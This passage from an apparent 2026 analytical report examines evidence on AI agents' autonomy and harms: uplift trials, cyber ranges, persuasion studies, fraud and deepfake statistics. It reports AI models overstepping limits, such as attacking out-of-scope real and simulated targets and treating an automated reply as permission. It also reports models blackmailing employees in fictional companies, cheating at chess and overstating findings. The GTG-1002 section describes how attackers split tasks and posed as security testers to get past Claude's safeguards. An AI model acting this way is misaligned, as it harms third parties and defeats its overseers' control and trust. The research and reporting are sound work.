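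One reader objected that an agent answering customer complaints would be busiest on weekdays even without human involvement, because that is when complaints arrive. This is a good objection, and the earlier figure raises another doubt. If supervised AI use follows card spending and autonomous use is spread evenly across the week, with 14.3% on Sunday, then the 9.8% Sunday share in late 2025 would mean that about 42% of AI use was autonomous, and the 6.3% share the following summer would mean that none was. That is hard to believe while agents were improving. The fall more likely reflects a change in who was using AI and for what. Kharazian's data are evidence against agents working around the clock at most companies, but they are little help in judging how closely people supervise AI on weekdays.

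Another reader wrote that the telecoms company AT&T has nearly 500 agentic workflows in use. Each reportedly started under human oversight and gains autonomy only when its accuracy passes the mid-to-high 90s. If so, the number of agents could grow much faster than their autonomy. The threshold makes sense for routine jobs, but 97% accuracy could be far too low for a job where one error costs $50,000.

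Banks are tightening these limits. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks have restricted their agents since experimental OpenAI models broke into outside companies' systems. Some limit how long an agent can keep working, block its access to passwords and separate it from critical systems. All major US banks still use agents, including in payments and wealth management, but one source said the break-ins had made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models.

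Banks are also shutting out other companies' agents. Customers had given AI assistants their banking passwords, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that some assistants seemed to go beyond what the customer had asked. Nobody has confirmed any loss of customers' money. The chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab spoke of blocking only "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab plans to let outside agents read balances but not move money, and the head of Bank of America has argued that a person should stay involved when money leaves an account. The break-even rule predicts this order, with payments among the last tasks handed to agents.

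Consumers also seem cautious. National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* cites surveys in which people were reluctant to let agents read their email, rebook travel, move money or shop unaided. This reluctance may fade once a product works well. But an assistant that saves someone ten minutes on a hotel booking has to be very reliable to be worth the risk of a wrong, non-refundable booking.

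### Scoring the forecasts of 2012

Karnofsky thought in 2012 that people should, by default, picture AGI as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that it was not obvious that developers would, or should, build AGI that way, and Gwern later predicted that agents would outcompete tools.

For a while events favoured Karnofsky. In early 2023 the most capable general-purpose systems were language models that produced answers for the user to act on. But programmers were already writing software to turn the models' text into actions, because they saw its commercial value. Both sides had also paid little attention to how easily people would be able to tell such systems what they wanted. For example, a chatbot asked how to fill a bucket does not usually suggest a plan that would flood the kitchen. This makes agents easier to sell, because a buyer can describe a job in a sentence and expect the system to interpret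 it sensibly.

The evidence since then supports different forecasts to different degrees:

| Forecast | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will be a tool by default (Karnofsky) | Right about the first widely used systems. Most individuals still use chatbots, but the leading developers now sell agents and rely on them for their own work. |
| Operators will drop review steps that have proved to work (Karnofsky) | Well supported among programmers, who auto-approve more as they gain experience. |
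| Buyers will prefer agents that finish the work (Gwern) | Well supported in software. Elsewhere adoption is growing mainly at large firms, and the effect on profits is unclear. |
| Human review will become the slowest step (Gwern) | Supported at Anthropic, with little evidence from other industries. |
| Reviewers will approve work without really checking it (Gwern) | Plausible, since fatigue affects how closely people monitor agents, but usage records cannot show what a reviewer read. |

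Gwern was more accurate than Karnofsky about whether AI systems would become agents. Gwern expected people to want agents and developers to supply them, and both happened within a decade of his essay. Karnofsky was more accurate about how people would adopt them, since most people have not handed over control in a single step, and the review steps they have dropped are mostly in work they can test.

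Gwern's technical forecast is harder to score because the same models now run both agents and chatbots. Johnston and colleagues found that during one week in June 2026, OpenAI's agent, Codex, used an external tool in 60.3% of its turns, and its chatbot, ChatGPT, did so in 21.9%.

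## Controlled tests of misuse and of uninstructed action

Records of tool use show how often AI systems act, but they reveal very little about the damage those systems could do. Researchers can test for misuse by giving people, or an AI system, a harmful task or a safe imitation of one and seeing how far they get. To test for uninstructed action, they give an agent a permitted task and see whether it breaks the limits they set. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run many tests of both kinds, often on the same models.

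### Novices in a laboratory

One fear about misuse is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better a person does a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as internet search. A chatbot could answer every question about viruses correctly and still provide no uplift if the answers are easy to find elsewhere or the person cannot do the laboratory work.

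*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of uplift, meaning how much AI improved participants' performance. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks, which used a harmless virus and together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the objectives but gave no instructions on how to reach them. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

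| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row was the trial's main result, and it shows no benefit from AI. The results for growing cells are more favourable to AI, and the people who had it also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Across the project, the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so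 it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The trial does not show that AI gave no help, because so few people finished the core tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The researchers designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual success rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but poor evidence against a moderate uplift.

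The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The time horizons that METR measures have grown enormously since then, but skill at software doesn't translate directly into help with laboratory work, so how much more newer models would help depends largely on what held the novices back. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed to analyse genetic sequences, and a better model may well fix that. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show people what to do with their hands, and a better chatbot might not close that gap.

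The participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The group's belief that AI was helping fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do. But the trial also spared participants some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project.

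The British government has made a stronger claim about uplift. In a December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. This is compatible with the trial if AI helps with particular steps but rarely gets a novice through a whole project.

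The effect of a given uplift depends on how many people try and what share would succeed without AI. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something dangerous and 1% would manage it without AI. An uplift of 1.42 would raise the expected number of successes from 10 to about 14. If only five people try, the same uplift would raise the expected number by about 0.02.

### Simulated break-ins

Computer attacks are easier to test because an AI agent can carry out the whole attack itself. AISI builds simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", and measures how far an agent can get into them. In one range, going from a first look at the network to full control takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all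 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could be due to chance. The difference between Mythos Preview and its predecessors, none of which had finished, is less likely to be.

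However, the network was an easy target. It had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the agent for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route planted for the attacker to find. Two models released in 2026 solved it. AISI had predicted that none would, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

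| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is good evidence of reliability on this network, since a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding every time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. A set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and its software lacked the latest security updates. It was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

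Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation of the model against current commercial software and hardware. The model did much better than an earlier one on easy, medium and hard challenges, but solved none in the "Elite" class.

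AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk requests.

These tests measure what an AI agent can do. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker. To illustrate uplift with invented numbers, an agent might raise a skilled criminal's chance of breaking into a network from 80% to 90%, and a novice's from 1% to 60%. The skilled criminal would benefit mainly from lower costs and more simultaneous attacks. The novice would gain an ability he almost entirely lacked, which is the danger that RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes. RAND also calls for tests with active defenders, because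 agents have nearly reached the limit of what tests without them can measure.

Developers set their own danger thresholds, which determine what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" risk for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the next level up. These ratings are a company's judgement of its own product, not a measurement of harm. Still, crossing a threshold obliges the company to restrict something it would like to sell, so an admission that a model has crossed one is more credible than a denial would be. The admission also has some advertising value, because customers who defend networks want the most capable model.

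### Persuasion

Fraudsters and propagandists need to persuade people, and AISI and the University of Oxford have tested how well AI does this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

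| Human persuaders | Average change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The expert human debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance, and the best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they still fell about four points short of the AI.

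AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with replies of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far the person's opinion moved. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which would help a liar, who can make up any number of them.

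In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6p, and conversations with AI raised it by 21.3p. The experiment shows that AI can get people to give away money as well as change their survey answers, though giving to a children's charity isn't a harm.

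Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The earlier conversations also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about a single conversation held long before an election, but much less so about fraud, because the victim only has to believe the story until the payment goes through.

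The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and usually stayed in the political conversations for about 14 minutes, but a stranger who receives an unexpected message may not reply. A fraudster using AI can make up for a low response rate by contacting far more people, since he no longer needs a person to conduct each conversation. The experiments measured how persuasive a conversation is, but for fraud the number of conversations may matter more.

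### Blackmail in fictional companies

In all of these tests, researchers told the AI to pursue the stand-in for harm. In experiments published in 2025 as "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic tested what models would do without such an order. According to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), an account by the law firm DLA Piper, the researchers placed 16 leading models in fictional companies. Each model had an ordinary business goal, access to sensitive invented information, and tools such as email to act on it. The researchers then created a conflict, for instance by changing the company's direction so that it clashed with the model's goal. Every model did something harmful in at least some cases. In the most famous scenario, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and used the affair to blackmail him.

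*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, argues that people were reading too much into such results. The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Anthropic's own supplementary material acknowledges. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. The paper compares the model to an actor, whose willingness to break a rival's kneecaps on stage is little evidence of how he behaves at home. But even if the model is only playing a character, as in the earlier view of language models, it could still do harm if it has a real email account.

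The paper's title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers raised chimpanzees almost as their own children and collected impressive anecdotes. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimp named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They object that much of it relies on anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated terms.

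One of Summerfield and colleagues' examples is GPT-4's lie to a worker about having a vision impairment. A researcher had suggested the website where the model found the worker, and did the browsing for it. Another example is a study of models playing chess against a much stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 often tried to cheat, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and some of those may just have been bad moves.

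They also suggest a control for the many experiments in which a model has to choose between conflicting instructions, such as finishing its work and shutting itself down. Researchers could give the model an equally strong conflict over something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as much over the desserts, the shutdown result may show confusion rather than a wish to survive.

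This would help explain the behaviour, but a confused agent can still be dangerous if it fails to follow an instruction to shut down. The criticism applies most strongly to using a contrived experiment to estimate how common harmful behaviour is. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to confidential email has good reason to care that the behaviour is possible.

### AISI's agents on the live internet

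A year later, AISI accidentally found clearer evidence of uninstructed action when agents in its July 2026 cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all by two of the seven models tested. Nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone, and the tests, unlike those involving fictional companies, were not designed to produce bad behaviour.

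| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so the table does not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about 21% of the time. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity by the agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. That agent's behaviour therefore made similar behaviour more likely in later runs.

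Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents had internet access so they could download tools, and that none broke out of AISI's secure test environment. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised mainly by the lack of network restrictions. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters.

His objection is a fair criticism of AISI's precautions, but it doesn't show that the agents did what they were told. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but not what the agents could use the internet for. A locksmith hired to test the doors of one warehouse would know not to trick the neighbours into handing over their keys, even if the contract didn't mention them. The American definition of a control incident includes implicit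 limits for the same reason. AISI also explains that its hacking tests always have a defined scope and rules, so an agent can break the rules even when its task is to break into things.

The task may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear impossible to the agent unless it went beyond the intended limits. But other agents went beyond those limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably because a genie grants wishes in ways the wisher would not have accepted. It also fits Soares's argument that training a system to finish difficult tasks trains it to get around obstacles. The agents were still trying to complete the task AISI had set, so the incident provides little evidence that they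 had other goals.

AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its early analysis was mixed. An agent that thinks it is in a game may have less worrying motives, but the people it contacts receive the same messages. AISI attributes the lack of harm largely to human vigilance, and says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Its staff noticed the activity through general security monitoring three days after it began, then stopped every run within an hour.

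### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then tested for similar behaviour without putting outsiders at risk. It built a simulation that included imitation internet targets and ran three OpenAI models in it, again with their filters against cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each one completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope:

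| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on the simulated internet targets. This is better evidence than the July incident that an agent can break an explicit limit, because an oversight in the instructions can't explain these attacks.

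Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have said no, so asking could help when someone answers but do little in an unattended run. It also makes some of the attacks harder to classify as misuse or uninstructed action, because a vague reply lets the agent decide without telling it to attack.

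The test's main weakness is that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently. It might attack more freely because no one can get hurt, or hold back because it expects evaluators to read the log. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, citing the transcripts and the earlier incidents.

A completed attack also requires two things, since the model has to attempt it and be good enough to succeed:

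share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

As an invented example, Sol might attempt an attack in 25% of runs and succeed in a quarter of those attempts, completing attacks in 6.3% of runs. Astra might attempt one in 36.5% of runs and succeed in four-fifths of those attempts, completing attacks in 29.2% of runs. Astra would then complete almost five times as many attacks as Sol over the same number of runs, with only about one and a half times as many attempts. AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation. But the figures for completed attacks alone do not show how much more willing Astra was to attack.

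OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion from its own tests. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, reports that in one OpenAI test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket complains that the launch announcement left out outside evaluators' less favourable results, though OpenAI included them in the longer technical document published with the model.

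Both sets of results could be correct. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra improved dramatically over Sol in some tests but only two- or threefold in realistic work environments. The essay attributes this to training that removed particular bad behaviours without fixing their cause, and says the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. That claim is too strong, because the tests also differ in what tempts the model, how clearly they state the limits and how difficult the task is, and any of these could produce different rates. But the essay gives a good reason to trust a perfect score less when the test resembles a problem the developer already knew about. AISI acknowledges a similar limitation in its own simulation, which drew on earlier incidents and could miss new kinds of failure.

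### From test results to real-world rates

The tests of misuse assume that someone wants to do harm. Hong and colleagues paid novices to attempt the laboratory work, and AISI ordered its agents to break into the simulated networks. To get from such results to the number of successful attacks, one would need roughly the following calculation:

successful misuse = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share who then succeed

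Suppose 2,000 people try to use an AI agent to break into companies, 5% get past its safeguards, and half of those succeed. That makes 50 successful attacks. If only 20 people try with the same AI system, the expected number is 0.5. A cyber range provides some evidence about how often people succeed once they are past the safeguards, but none about how many people will try.

For agents acting without instruction, nobody needs to want the harm, but the agent needs enough access to cause it:

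uninstructed harm = agent runs × share with enough access and temptation × share that break the limits × share that nobody stops

AISI's 29.2% is an estimate of the third term, under conditions that made the behaviour unusually easy to see. Out of 10 million agent runs, if one in 100,000 took place under similar conditions and existing controls failed to stop a tenth of the attacks, there would be about three harmful cases (10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.292 × 0.1). If one run in 1,000 took place under such conditions, there would be about 290. The test can't show how common these conditions are, so comparing its 29.2% with the 100% success rate on Zero Energy doesn't show which risk is larger.

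Removing the safeguards also means something different in each kind of test. A criminal has a reason to get around them, and sometimes can. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, AISI had bypassed the protections of every system it had tested by late 2025, although the time its experts needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A misuse test without safeguards therefore gives a fair idea of what a determined attacker could do after some work, but not of what a casual one could do.

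An ordinary company has no reason to disable the filters on its own agent, so AISI's tests probably overstate the danger of uninstructed attacks in an office. Developers and evaluators do run models without filters, as AISI did in July. AISI warns that harm may come from agents used in internal research or given privileged access, as well as from misuse of public models. OpenAI's agents were running under the same conditions when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, also in July.

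A better estimate for ordinary work would start from the tasks people give to agents. OpenAI did something similar by running Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. The LessWrong essay reports that serious misaligned actions, ones a reasonable user would strongly object to, were about half as common with Astra as with Sol, while lesser ones were almost equally common. OpenAI ran the simulation itself, and its staff use agents more heavily than almost anyone else. As with records of past losses, even a sample this large can easily miss a rare disaster.

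## Recorded misuse of AI by people

Controlled tests don't show how many people try to misuse AI or for what purposes. Evidence on this comes mainly from AI companies that catch people misusing their models, from crime statistics, and from databases of news reports. These sources use different methods to determine whether AI was involved, and all of them miss many cases.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

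The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

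The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source security tools. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

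| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Named the organisations to attack |
| Getting in | Scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move from scanning to attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen passwords and access to the most sensitive systems |
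| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Decided what to take |

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and pattern of activity, but gives no formula. The share depends on what one counts. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At the midpoint of each range, the person accounted for about 4% of the total time, but also decided whether the attack would go ahead.

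GTG-1002 is therefore a case of misuse in which the AI was an agent. Claude chose and carried out long series of actions, but people picked the victims and wanted the harm. The attackers gave Claude the laborious steps and kept the decisions where a mistake could expose them, roughly as the break-even rule predicts.

Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reports that the security expert Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that other organisations can look for in their own networks. He also thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, experts thought Anthropic had played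 down the human role. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers similar doubts.

The missing traces are a serious weakness, because outsiders cannot confirm who the attackers were or how much they achieved. The attack's speed is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that the AI made thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second. This rate is good evidence that nobody typed each command, but ordinary scanning software is also faster than a person.

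Anthropic's own report also contains some of the best reasons for caution. Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. A handful of successes in about 30 attempts seems unimpressive, though nobody knows how a skilled human team would have done against the same targets. Even if the AI did half the work instead of 90%, the campaign would still be misuse carried out with an agent.

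### Old crimes with less labour

Most of the criminals Anthropic catches use AI less ambitiously. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the work was preparation for an attack. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, and a similar share to disguise malicious files. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

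The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and her co-authors acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, so the sample may over-represent heavy users of Claude. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score even though some low-risk accounts had used as many hacking techniques. It differed from those accounts in having software that let Claude carry out one step after another.

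A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks before AI, but that AI has increased the scale and severity of this.

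A Russian espionage group came closer to doing something new by using AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. Spies have always replaced tools that defenders could recognise, but this used to take time and skilled labour. If agents can do it quickly and cheaply, a security company gains much less from learning to recognise any one piece of malware. Anthropic says attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory".

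A Microsoft report from July 2026 supports one part of the Russian case. The group took over systems at three or more companies that run Wi-Fi for hotel guests, then sent guests to pages that delivered malware. Microsoft calls this method CaptiveCrunch. Its report makes the account of the attacks more credible, but the delivery method does not show how much of the work AI did.

People have also reportedly used Google's and OpenAI's models for fraud and propaganda, both of which long predate chatbots. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) summarises new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In one, Google alleges that a group called Outsider Enterprise used its Gemini model to make fake websites for text-message scams. In another, accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy.

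The 2026 cases therefore mostly involve old crimes that now take less work, but this can still lead to much more harm. Suppose a hacker has 1,000 hours a year, spends 20 hours on each target and succeeds 10% of the time. He attacks 50 targets and breaks into five. If an agent cuts his own work to two hours per target, he can attack 500. Even if his success rate falls to 4%, he breaks into 20.

Anthropic claims that people no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. When AI makes a crime easy enough for someone who could not have committed it before, that person has gained a new ability. But investigators judged how much AI helped from cases they had caught, without comparing them to similar criminals working without AI. Anthropic also describes its cases as notable and novel, not typical, so they are better evidence of what some attackers can do with AI than of how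 most attackers use it.

### Fraud

Fraud is the easiest misuse to measure in money. In April 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published its report for 2025, the first to include a section on AI. The centre received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. Complaints about all internet crime numbered more than a million, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). AI-related complaints made up roughly 2% of the total but about 4% of the losses.

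The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, around twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. That is about 71%, compared with about 41% of losses from all internet crime. Because investment scams tend to cause large losses with or without AI, the higher average does not mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can take.

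The FBI's figure is also a poor measure of the losses AI caused. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains that it covers complaints that "contained references to" AI. A man who hears his daughter's cloned voice on the phone may never learn that AI produced it, in which case his complaint would not be counted. Someone else's complaint might be counted only because a fake investment site promised to trade with AI. The FBI says the total may be too low.

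Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would include some that would have succeeded without it. Suppose the complaints cover a quarter of the real losses from AI-assisted fraud, and 60% of that money would have gone to a scammer anyway. The losses caused by AI would then be:

$893 million / 0.25 × 0.4 ≈ $1.4 billion

If the complaints covered every case and the 60% stayed the same, the estimate would be about $357 million. The official figure is good evidence that AI-assisted fraud is already costly, but the amount AI added could fall anywhere within a wide range.

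Most official crime categories do not specify the tools used. IC3 lists $929 million in losses from romance and other confidence scams, and $797.9 million from people posing as government officials. Scammers could use chatbots and cloned voices in both, but the totals do not separate the cases that involved AI.

### Sexual deepfakes

AI's role is easier to establish in sexual deepfakes, because the harm comes from an image or video that the AI produced. Before AI, faking such pictures required editing skills that most school pupils lacked. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes 12 cases of AI-generated sexual abuse or intimate images, three of which concern pictures of students or classmates.

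The number of cases is much harder to establish. One of the 12 entries covers a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography, yet it counts once, as an entry about a single picture would. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that also counts events. Its entry for the 12 deepfake pornography sites that New York authorities shut down in September 2026 gives little information about how many people appeared on them.

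OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) reports that the volume of deepfakes grew by nearly 900%. That figure covers all fake faces and voices, including those used in scams and political misinformation, so it doesn't measure the increase in victims of sexual deepfakes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that surveys are better than incident reports for measuring a harm this common. A survey could count victims who never told the police or a reporter.

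### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and experts, and its editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles into incidents and hazards, where a hazard is a harm that could plausibly happen but has not. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the tracker classifies 1,600 of these incidents by cause, harm and severity.

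The July 2026 figures from the AI Incident Database cover 988 incidents coded under MIT's scheme:

| Question | Answer | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the main cause? | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Was the harm intended? | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
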